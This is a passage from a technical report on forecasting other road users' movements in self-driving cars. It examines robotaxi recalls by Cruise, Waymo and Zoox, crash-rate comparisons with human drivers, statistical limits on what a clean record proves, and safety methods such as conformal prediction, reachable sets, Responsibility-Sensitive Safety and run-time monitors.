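Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so WOMD probably contains some. The failure would still be hard to reproduce with WOMD, because nothing in its clean track of a slowing bus would cause a predictor to make this mistake.

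### One pickup, two collisions

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove along the centre turn lane while the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

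In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its cars predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither document gives the predicted path, but a plausible guess is that the software predicted the pickup would go where it was pointing and leave the lane. A constant-velocity model ignores which way a vehicle points, so it would probably have predicted the pickup's motion well, although such a model did far worse than a learned one on WOMD.

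WOMD probably does not include a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo had driven roughly 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. If a fleet meets one such vehicle in that distance, the dataset's 574 hours would have about a one-in-700 chance of including one, assuming ordinary driving at 40 km/h. The team that built WOMD searched for unusual clips, but none of the searches it described was for towed vehicles.

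### A car that crept forward and stopped

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph (64 km/h) in Las Vegas when a car edged towards its lane from a driveway. The robotaxi predicted that the car would pull out. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, but the other car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. No one was injured.

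Zoox described the error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) as an "inaccurately confident prediction". Its simulations showed that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Stopping distance may explain this. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 32 metres from 40 mph but in 12 metres from 25 mph, so a slower car has more room to correct its plan once the other driver stops. Zoox paused all its driverless cars, then restarted those on slower roads two days later and the rest after updating the software.

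Drivers often creep out of driveways and stop, so any large dataset contains this case, but the scores can miss errors in the predicted probabilities. Suppose half of such drivers pull out and half stop, but a predictor gives "pulls out" a probability of 0.95 every time. Both paths are among its six forecasts, so its minADE and miss rate are the same as if it had assigned 0.50. Mean average precision would not reveal the full size of the error either, but a calibration test would easily detect it.

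The reports also give the dates on which the affected software went into use and the dates of the fixes.

| Case | Vehicles affected | Affected software in use before the crash | From crash to completed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 80 | 3 weeks | 33 days |
| Cruise, bus | 300 | 10 weeks | 2 days |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 21 months | 32 days |
| Zoox, driveway | 270 | 8 months | 9 days |

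The third column shows how long a fault can remain unnoticed in a small fleet. A quick fix is welcome, but two days is very little time to check that changing the forecasts for articulated vehicles has not made others worse.

### Recalls with other stated causes

Waymo's school-bus recall only partly concerns prediction. Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again before the lights went out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no such problem until a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what others intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo's fix gives priority to staying stopped for the school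 bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Violations continued after Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest just days earlier. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.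 The cause Waymo found in 2025 may have been only one of several.

Failures in construction zones have followed a similar course. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes or ramps 13 times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed freeway driving. That autumn, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in other states as well.

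Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19. One covers closed freeway lanes and still has no final remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. On May 8, a robotaxi stopped at an officer's signal, then lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Before the Cruise bus crash, the sensors also lost sight of part of the bus, but Cruise's software relied too heavily on that hidden section, while Waymo's stopped taking account of the hidden officer.

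The flooded-road recall did not involve forecasting other road users. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Earlier Waymo recalls involved stationary obstacles, a utility pole in one (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*) and gates and chains in another (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*).

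TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, so the November filings bring the total to at least eight. Waymo blamed one of the eight directly on a forecast and another partly on one. That suggests prediction is not the main source of the defects that lead to recalls, though each recall represents a type of defect, however often it occurs. Many small prediction errors would never appear in these reports if another part of the system caught each one.

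### Prediction or planning?

In its summary of the 2022 Cruise recall, quoted in Claims Journal, NHTSA wrote that the software might "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" when that vehicle suddenly changed course, without specifying which. An incorrect prediction would be a fault in the predictor, while an insufficient reaction could be a fault in the planner or in how quickly any part of the system responded.

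A Zoox recall from March 2025 is harder still to classify. According to NHTSA (2025), its cars could brake hard without warning when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crossing. The predictor may have wrongly expected the cyclist to ride into the car's path, or it may have correctly given that a probability of, say, 2% and the planner braked as if it were 90%. An outside observer could not tell which had happened, because the car would brake the same way in either case.

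Zoox found 62 occasions in 2025 when its cars crossed a lane line unnecessarily near a junction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company lists mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic as causes. Deciding that a car is double-parked partly means predicting that it will not move off, but Zoox calls the error a labelling mistake.

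A developer can test whether a bad forecast caused a crash by replaying the recorded seconds before it, with the forecast replaced by what other road users actually did. If the planner avoids the crash, the forecast was the problem. If it still crashes, better prediction would not have helped. Bouzidi and colleagues' simple planner crashed in six of 50 scenes even with perfect forecasts. Cruise's statement that its new release would have avoided the Prius is weaker evidence of a forecasting failure, because the release changed several things at once.

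Outsiders cannot run this test without the logs and the software. For a design like Waymo's World Decoder, which forecasts traffic and proposes the car's path in one component, even the developer may find it hard to replace one output without changing the other. NHTSA is investigating why a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. To establish whether a forecast caused the collision, investigators would need to know how the car's software predicted the child would move.

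### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Its latest analysis compares its crash rates in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports and traffic volumes on city streets. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

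Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also gives the number of crashes avoided in each group. Dividing that number by the percentage reduction gives the crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the avoided crashes from that result gives roughly how many Waymo had.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
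| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 | 406 | 16 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 92 | 6 |

The figure for serious crashes is based on about three events. Random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

Human drivers do not report every minor injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash count to correct for this. Clubic gives the correction as 32%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75%.

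Another objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that also used a benchmark of the newest human-driven cars, with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment in the comparison cars made little difference, since Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those cars and 92% lower than for all cars.

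Robotaxis often drive empty between trips, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. Some crashes that would have injured a driver therefore injure nobody, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving. The insurance data do not fully account for this difference, which affects the pedestrian figures much less because the person at risk is outside the car.

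Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents, Infobae reports. The incidents behind Waymo's recalls support this criticism. The school-bus violations in the 2025 recall and the freeway closures caused no collisions, so they do not count toward a crash rate. The human benchmark also covers only city streets.

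### Comparisons from outside the company

The main independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. It covers 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. IIHS reports that the Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

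Robotaxi companies have to report contact that most drivers would never mention to the police. To compare robotaxis fairly with human drivers, researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and kept those that an ordinary person would probably have reported. About 22% qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver (Carrier Management, 2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

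With 64 crashes, chance variation alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The researchers also had to judge which crashes to count, which adds uncertainty. But if they had missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still have been 37% lower than the rate for human drivers. The study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

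Waymo's crash rates relative to human drivers differ by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists rates 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A single national percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a fleet will do in a city it has just entered.

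Earlier research found similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million Waymo miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operated. IIHS President David Harkey agrees that they are safer "on a limited scale", but warns that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

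In public debate, people sometimes confuse crash counts with crash rates. The number of crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but its crashes per million miles fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Why a crash rate does not measure the predictor

A wrong forecast causes a crash only if everything else fails to prevent it. Suppose a predictor makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles. If emergency braking and the planner's safety margins prevent a crash after 99.9% of these errors, and other drivers avoid 90% of the remaining crashes, the fleet has one such crash every 100 million miles. If a new predictor makes ten times as many dangerous errors but better braking raises the 99.9% to 99.99%, the crash rate stays the same.

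Some crash types are more informative about prediction than the total number of crashes. A predictor that often wrongly expected people to cut in or step out would make the car brake for no visible reason, and drivers behind would run into it more often. IIHS found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven ones, so false alarms do not seem to cause many crashes. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often. But a car that leaves a longer gap would get both results even with a mediocre predictor.

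*Where ADS Crashes Differ* separates crashes on turns across oncoming traffic from other turning crashes. These crashes come closest to testing how well a system forecasts what another driver will do, but a planner that waits for very large gaps can avoid them without good forecasts. The low crash rates therefore show that the rest of Waymo's system usually compensates for whatever errors its predictor makes on city streets. They do not show how many errors the predictor makes, or whether another company could use it safely with a different planner.

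### What a record without failures proves

A developer may want to argue from a clean record that a failure is rare. Suppose a car makes *n* left turns, each with the same independent probability *p* of a crash, and has none. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

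This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 turns without a crash, the true rate could still be 1 in 100.

Before the collision with the Prius, Cruise had made about 123,560 driverless left turns without a crash of this kind. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate was about 1 in 41,000 turns. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 of these turns a day would have one such crash about every four days. To show a rate below 1 in 10 million, the same fleet would need 30 million turns without such a crash, which would take about eight years.

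Fatal crashes are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. If the target is 1.3, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000013, or about 230 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

Waymo has driven further than that, but distance alone is not enough to answer the question. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, including deaths in crashes that another driver caused. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is the wrong target for a fleet on city streets. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

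The test is also hard to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 230 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing by recording none. Developers and regulators rely on injury crashes instead because these crashes are common enough to count, but this assumes that whatever reduces injuries also reduces deaths.

### Repeated situations and new software

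The rule assumes independent trials, but robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so if one car misjudges a scene, the next one to arrive will probably do so too. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, and seven drove into Bay Area freeway construction on the same day in May 2026. If 100,000 left turns consist of 10,000 different situations, each repeated ten times with the same result, *n* is 10,000 and the upper bound is ten times higher.

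Software updates further weaken the count as evidence. Cruise's fault with articulated buses came with a release in January 2023, and Waymo's school-bus behaviour first appeared with its August 2025 release. Miles driven before those updates contained no evidence of either problem. Cruise's 123,560 left turns probably also span several releases. The release involved in the crash had been in use for three weeks, and the 80 vehicles would have had to average about 74 left turns each per day to reach that total.

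Restarting the count of miles and deaths with every release leaves very little evidence about any one release. Waymo drove 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or about 550,000 a day. It began replacing its August 2025 release 11 weeks after that release came out. At the 2026 pace, a release replaced after 11 weeks would cover about 42 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 7.1 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

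How much of a car's earlier driving record still applies after a software update depends on what changed. An update to the pickup logic does not alter the brakes, so the earlier miles remain evidence about braking. A retrained predictor is one of the hardest cases because it may rely on different neighbours from the old one, as the retraining test in *Super Agents and Confounders* showed. After retraining, a developer still has good reason to rely on the old miles for the car's steering and sensors, but much less reason to rely on them for its forecasts.

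A growing fleet will at least find such faults sooner. If a vehicle towed at an odd angle appears once in 10 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have encountered its first after years of driverless driving. At its mid-2026 pace, it would encounter one about every 18 days.

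## Bounding and detecting wrong forecasts

No fleet can drive each software release far enough to prove that its dangerous forecasts are rare, so developers also need ways to keep the car safe when a forecast is wrong. They can add a margin based on past errors, plan around everything another road user could physically do, or run a monitor that warns when forecasts start to fail.

### Drawing a region from past errors

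Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to set a distance around the predicted path, giving a region that should contain the road user's true position a chosen share of the time. Calibrating the mode probabilities instead corrects the probability assigned to each path.

Suppose a developer wants 95% coverage for forecasts three seconds ahead. The developer takes 999 recorded cases that the predictor did not see in training, measures the forecast error in each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give the standard rule for choosing the margin. With *K* cases and an allowed miss rate ε, it is

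$$\hat q=U_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (K+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

where *U*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest error. Here *k* is 1,000 × 0.95, or 950. If the 950th smallest error is 2.4 metres, the developer draws a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres around every new forecast, and the planner keeps the car out of it.

If a new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The case falls inside the circle if its error is among the 950 smallest, which has a 95% chance of happening. This holds however good or bad the predictor is, although a poor one gets a larger circle. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 999 cases that the developer might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage usually lies between about 93.5% and 96.5%.

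A planner needs to avoid a road user's whole path, so *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest error along each path as its score, which gives a tube around the forecast. For several road users, *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Muthali, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the miss rate allowed for each one. If the chance of missing at least one of three road users may not exceed 5%, each is allowed a miss rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or 1.7%. This formula assumes that the road users move independently once their past is known, which is doubtful for two drivers negotiating a gap. Dividing 5% by three gives almost the same number without that assumption.

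### An average that can hide rare scenes

Suppose 1% of scenes are rare interactions, and the region misses the true position in all of them. If coverage is 96% in the other scenes, overall coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or just over 95%. The method still meets a 95% coverage guarantee, even though it fails in every rare interaction, and those are the scenes that matter most.

The 999 cases would include about ten of these rare ones, which would probably have the largest errors. Since the margin is the 950th smallest error, it would stay the same if those ten errors grew from 20 metres to 40. A target of 99.9% would take them into account, but the margin would then be the largest error, and a 40-metre circle around every car would leave nowhere to drive.

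*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) measured this effect on data unrelated to driving. In a dataset with 58 common cases for every rare one, coverage of the rare cases fell below 1%, although the overall target was 90%. Calibrating each class separately raised coverage of the rare class to an average of 92% across 15 datasets.

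Statisticians call this group-wise version Mondrian conformal prediction. It requires groups that do not overlap, as *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, so a developer who calibrates separately for junctions and for night driving has to decide where a junction at night belongs. Small groups also limit coverage. According to *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a medical study, when a group has too few cases to reach its target, its largest error serves as the margin and its coverage is only *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of cases. Ten cases give 91% coverage, and a group needs at least 19 cases for 95% and at least 999 for 99.9%.

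The car must also recognise the group when it makes the forecast. It can detect that it is turning left across traffic and use the margin for such turns, but it cannot identify an oncoming driver who is signalling right and will go straight until that driver fails to turn.

### Region sizes in different scenes

In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated eight-second forecasts separately for four types of nuPlan scene. They measured each error from the nearest mode, so a planner would have to avoid a region around every mode. They also estimated how long each forecast remains usable before the region becomes too large.

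| Scene type | Area, 80% target | Area, 95% target | Coverage, 95% target | Usable forecast, 80% target | Usable forecast, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 29 m² | 529 m² | 99.0% | 3.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 41 m² | 390 m² | 96.5% | 2.5 s | 0 s |
| Lane changes | 69 m² | 657 m² | 93.7% | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| Intersections | 303 m² | 1,312 m² | 95.8% | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |

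The paper calls the second group "roundabouts", but the nuPlan labels it lists are for pick-up and drop-off areas. Coverage is close to or above its target everywhere, but the regions are large. At intersections, the average region for a 95% target has the area of a square 36 metres on each side, which would block most junctions. The usable times depend on a risk threshold the team chose, so comparing them between scene types is more informative than their absolute values.

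A developer can avoid some of this waste by calibrating the gap between the self-driving car and other road users instead of those users' positions. Chang and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, using 150 nuPlan drives for calibration and 150 for testing. For each chosen plan, they subtracted the smallest actual gap from the smallest forecast gap. They then subtracted the conformal quantile of these differences from each new forecast gap and certified the plan if the result was not negative.

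With a single forecast and a 90% target, the amount was 1.43 metres, and 69% of plans received a certificate. With a 95% target, it was 3.66 metres, and only 41% of plans received one. Two cars that are each two metres wide and centred in neighbouring 3.2-metre lanes pass 1.2 metres apart. Both amounts are larger than that gap, so a plan to pass another car this way would not receive a certificate.

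Chang and Ahmed then replaced the single forecast with the average gap over the worst 10% or 30% of sampled futures. This estimate is already pessimistic where the futures differ widely, so the extra amount fell to 0.03 metres for a 90% coverage target and 0.24 metres for 95%. Between 84% and 87% of plans now received a certificate. Coverage met or exceeded its target in every version, ranging from 93.3% to 96.7% for the 90% target. A certificate was wrong in at most three of the 150 test drives.

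With each city calibrated separately, the single-forecast margin at 90% was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. Each figure comes from only 50 drives, and a few large errors explain the Singapore figure. Even so, a company that calibrated in one city and then drove in another could start with a margin much too small.

### When the car's own driving changes the errors

Conformal prediction assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. Moving to a new city can break this assumption, and so can a change in how the car drives. Suppose a developer collects forecast errors while the car drives close to other vehicles, then uses those errors to make it keep its distance. Other drivers respond to the more cautious car, so their movements no longer match the ones the developer measured.

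Binny and Dixit simulated small groups of vehicles that reacted to one another. With two vehicles, one of which used conformal regions, the assumption failed in a way that made the regions more cautious than intended. They missed only 0.3% of positions, against a target of 15%. Collisions fell from 43% of runs to none, while the average travel time rose 25%, from 6.10 to 7.64 seconds. That average excludes the 9.5% of runs in which the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds.

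When three vehicles all used conformal regions, the assumption failed in the unsafe direction, with a measured miss rate of 40.4% against a target of 10%. Only 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, because a vehicle can leave its region without hitting anyone.

Their remedy is to calibrate, drive with the new margins, collect new errors and calibrate again until the margins settle. After four rounds, the three-vehicle miss rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each time. For two vehicles, travel time fell to 6.7–6.8 seconds, with collisions in 0.5–1.5% of runs. However, when they kept recalibrating the three-vehicle system without retraining, the margins began to change again.

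Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that this guarantee applies only once the margins have settled, although the car has to drive before then. They add a safety allowance to every update:

$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

Here *q* is the margin from the latest errors, π is the car's planned sequence of controls, and β limits how far other people's paths can shift when those controls change. In the paper's simulation of a car and a pedestrian who backs away from it, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell to nearly zero, against a target of 90%. This is a severe test because the predictor was designed to ignore the pedestrian's reaction. The version with the allowance kept its coverage at the target, with a margin of about 0.78 metres instead of 0.54.

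The weak point is β, because nobody knows its value for real pedestrians. The researchers could calculate it in the simulation because they wrote the rule the pedestrian followed. For a real person who freezes or turns back when the car speeds up slightly, β could exceed any modest estimate.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address changes in a car's surroundings, such as denser traffic. They measure the change while driving, generate artificial errors to match, and add a margin in case those errors are wrong. In a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles, coverage stayed at its 90% target across ten altered settings. Generating the artificial errors lengthened each planning step from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, which is too slow for a robotaxi like Zoox's.

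### Adjusting the margin on the road

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the exchangeability assumption and corrects the margin continually. Muthali and colleagues use the rule

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\xi\,(\text{miss}-\alpha)$$

where θ controls the size of the region, ξ is the step size, and "miss" is 1 if the true movement fell outside the region and 0 otherwise. With α at 5%, each miss enlarges the region by 0.95 steps and each hit shrinks it by 0.05. The two balance when one case in 20 is a miss.

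The test used 200 WOMD scenes, with the first seven seconds of each for adjusting the regions and the last three for planning. Coverage was 96.5–99.7% against a 95% target. The regions averaged 61 square metres at half a second and 3,885 at three seconds. The car had no collisions, but it covered only 54% of the distance to the place the human driver had reached. The other cars replayed their recorded movements, so they could not react to its slow progress. With only 200 scenes, zero collisions is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to 1.5%.

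The adaptive guarantee holds only on average over time, which Rahaman and colleagues note does not ensure safety at each moment. A method could satisfy it by drawing a region around the whole junction 19 times out of 20 and no region the other time. The margin also widens only after misses, so it is most likely to be too small just after the traffic has changed, and a miss in a three-second forecast can be detected only three seconds later. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) directly adjusts how cautiously the car acts instead of the size of a region, but it also controls only the average loss.

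### Bounds that do not use the learned forecast

A reachable set contains every position a road user could reach within stated physical limits. If the oncoming car at the junction is travelling at 14 metres per second and can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and brake at up to 8, it will be between 12 and 34 metres further on after two seconds. The calculation uses no probabilities, so "go straight" stays in the set even if the predictor assigns it too low a probability.

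*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses such sets to check each plan. The car always keeps a previously checked fail-safe path that ends in a safe state. It accepts a new plan only if it avoids all the reachable sets and leaves another fail-safe path for the next step. If a plan fails the check, the software gradually moves it towards the old fail-safe path until it passes.

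In the junction example, the self-driving car is 10 metres short of the oncoming lane and travelling at 5 metres per second. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the rate used in the 2018 study, it can stop in about 3 metres, so it can drive on for 1.4 seconds before it must decide whether to brake. By then, a driver who intends to turn right has been braking for 0.4 seconds. That driver could still accelerate and reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds later, but the self-driving car needs another 2.2 seconds to clear the lane. The self-driving car therefore has to stop every time, even though nine in ten drivers turn.

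Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) reduces this caution by assuming that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. They are meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, which still allows others to hit it. The minimum following distance is

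$$d_{\min}=\max\Bigl(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\Bigr)$$

where *v_r* is the speed of the car behind and *v_f* that of the car in front. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time ρ and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *B*.

For two cars travelling at 14 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 7 + 0.25 + 28.1 − 12.3, or about 23 metres. This rule would probably have helped in Cruise's bus crash, because it uses the speed of the bus section directly ahead, not the software's prediction for the hidden section.

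The result depends heavily on *B*. If the developer assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, 19 metres is enough. If the front car hits a barrier and stops instantly, the formula gives 35 metres. A car following at 23 metres would then have to brake at about 6 metres per second squared, instead of 4, to avoid a crash.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions such a model needs about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. These include how fast they may go, how hard they may brake or accelerate, how far they may move sideways and how quickly they respond. The standard doesn't set numerical values, so a developer has to choose them and justify them in its safety case.

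Every choice of assumptions about other road users either makes the car more cautious or excludes something that people do. On a two-lane road, any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line, and a car that guarded against this could never pass oncoming traffic. Developers exclude the swerve, so the guarantee does not cover it. An assumption that others keep to the speed limit would have excluded the Prius in Cruise's 2022 crash, which was going 60% over the limit.

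Conformal regions involve the same choice. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) clipped the regions around pedestrians so that a small robot could get through a crowd. The clipped regions contained 79–88% of the pedestrians' true positions, against a target of 90%.

Reachable sets and RSS also depend on perception. Neither can protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed unless the developer assumes that someone may be hidden there. But they do not share the predictor's mistakes, so they are better suited than a second learned forecast to checking plans based on the predictor's output.

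### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the predictor while the car drives and raises an alarm when the forecasts can no longer be trusted. In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) explain that the predictor's own confidence is not enough because its failures are often silent, meaning that the predicted paths still look plausible and the stated uncertainty does not rise.

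One kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, and another compares recent forecasts with what happened next. A common method for the second kind, CUSUM, keeps a running total of excess error. In a simplified form,

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-c)$$

where *e* is the latest error and *c* is an allowance for normal error. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.8 metres and the threshold is 2 metres. Normal errors of 0.3 metres keep the total at zero. If errors jump to 1.8 metres, each check adds 1 metre and the third check triggers the alarm.

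At ten checks a second, three checks take little time, but the monitor can measure each error only after the forecast period has passed. If it scores one-second forecasts, the alarm comes 1.2 seconds after the first bad forecast, by which time a car at 14 metres per second has travelled 17 metres. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that forecast errors switch between low and high levels as the driving context changes. A fixed threshold would therefore cause false alarms whenever the context became harder. Their monitor identifies the current error level and adjusts its threshold, which reduced both detection delay and false alarms on large driving datasets. The 2026 version works without a detailed model of failing forecasts. It has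 mathematical limits on detection delay and false alarms, and it shortened the delay on three datasets.

False alarms have to be extremely rare. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would interrupt the drive every 100 seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one in ten hours of driving, it could raise only one in 360,000 checks.

Detection is also far from reliable. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors of the car's own planned path, a related but different task. On 15 difficult unsafe cases, a rule-based monitor and a monitor that checks the time gap to the vehicle ahead each flagged four. SelfOracle, which learns to reconstruct familiar inputs and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning, flagged one or two, depending on the version. The rule-based monitor was fast, at 2.1 milliseconds per check, but with so few cases, its true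 detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 55%.

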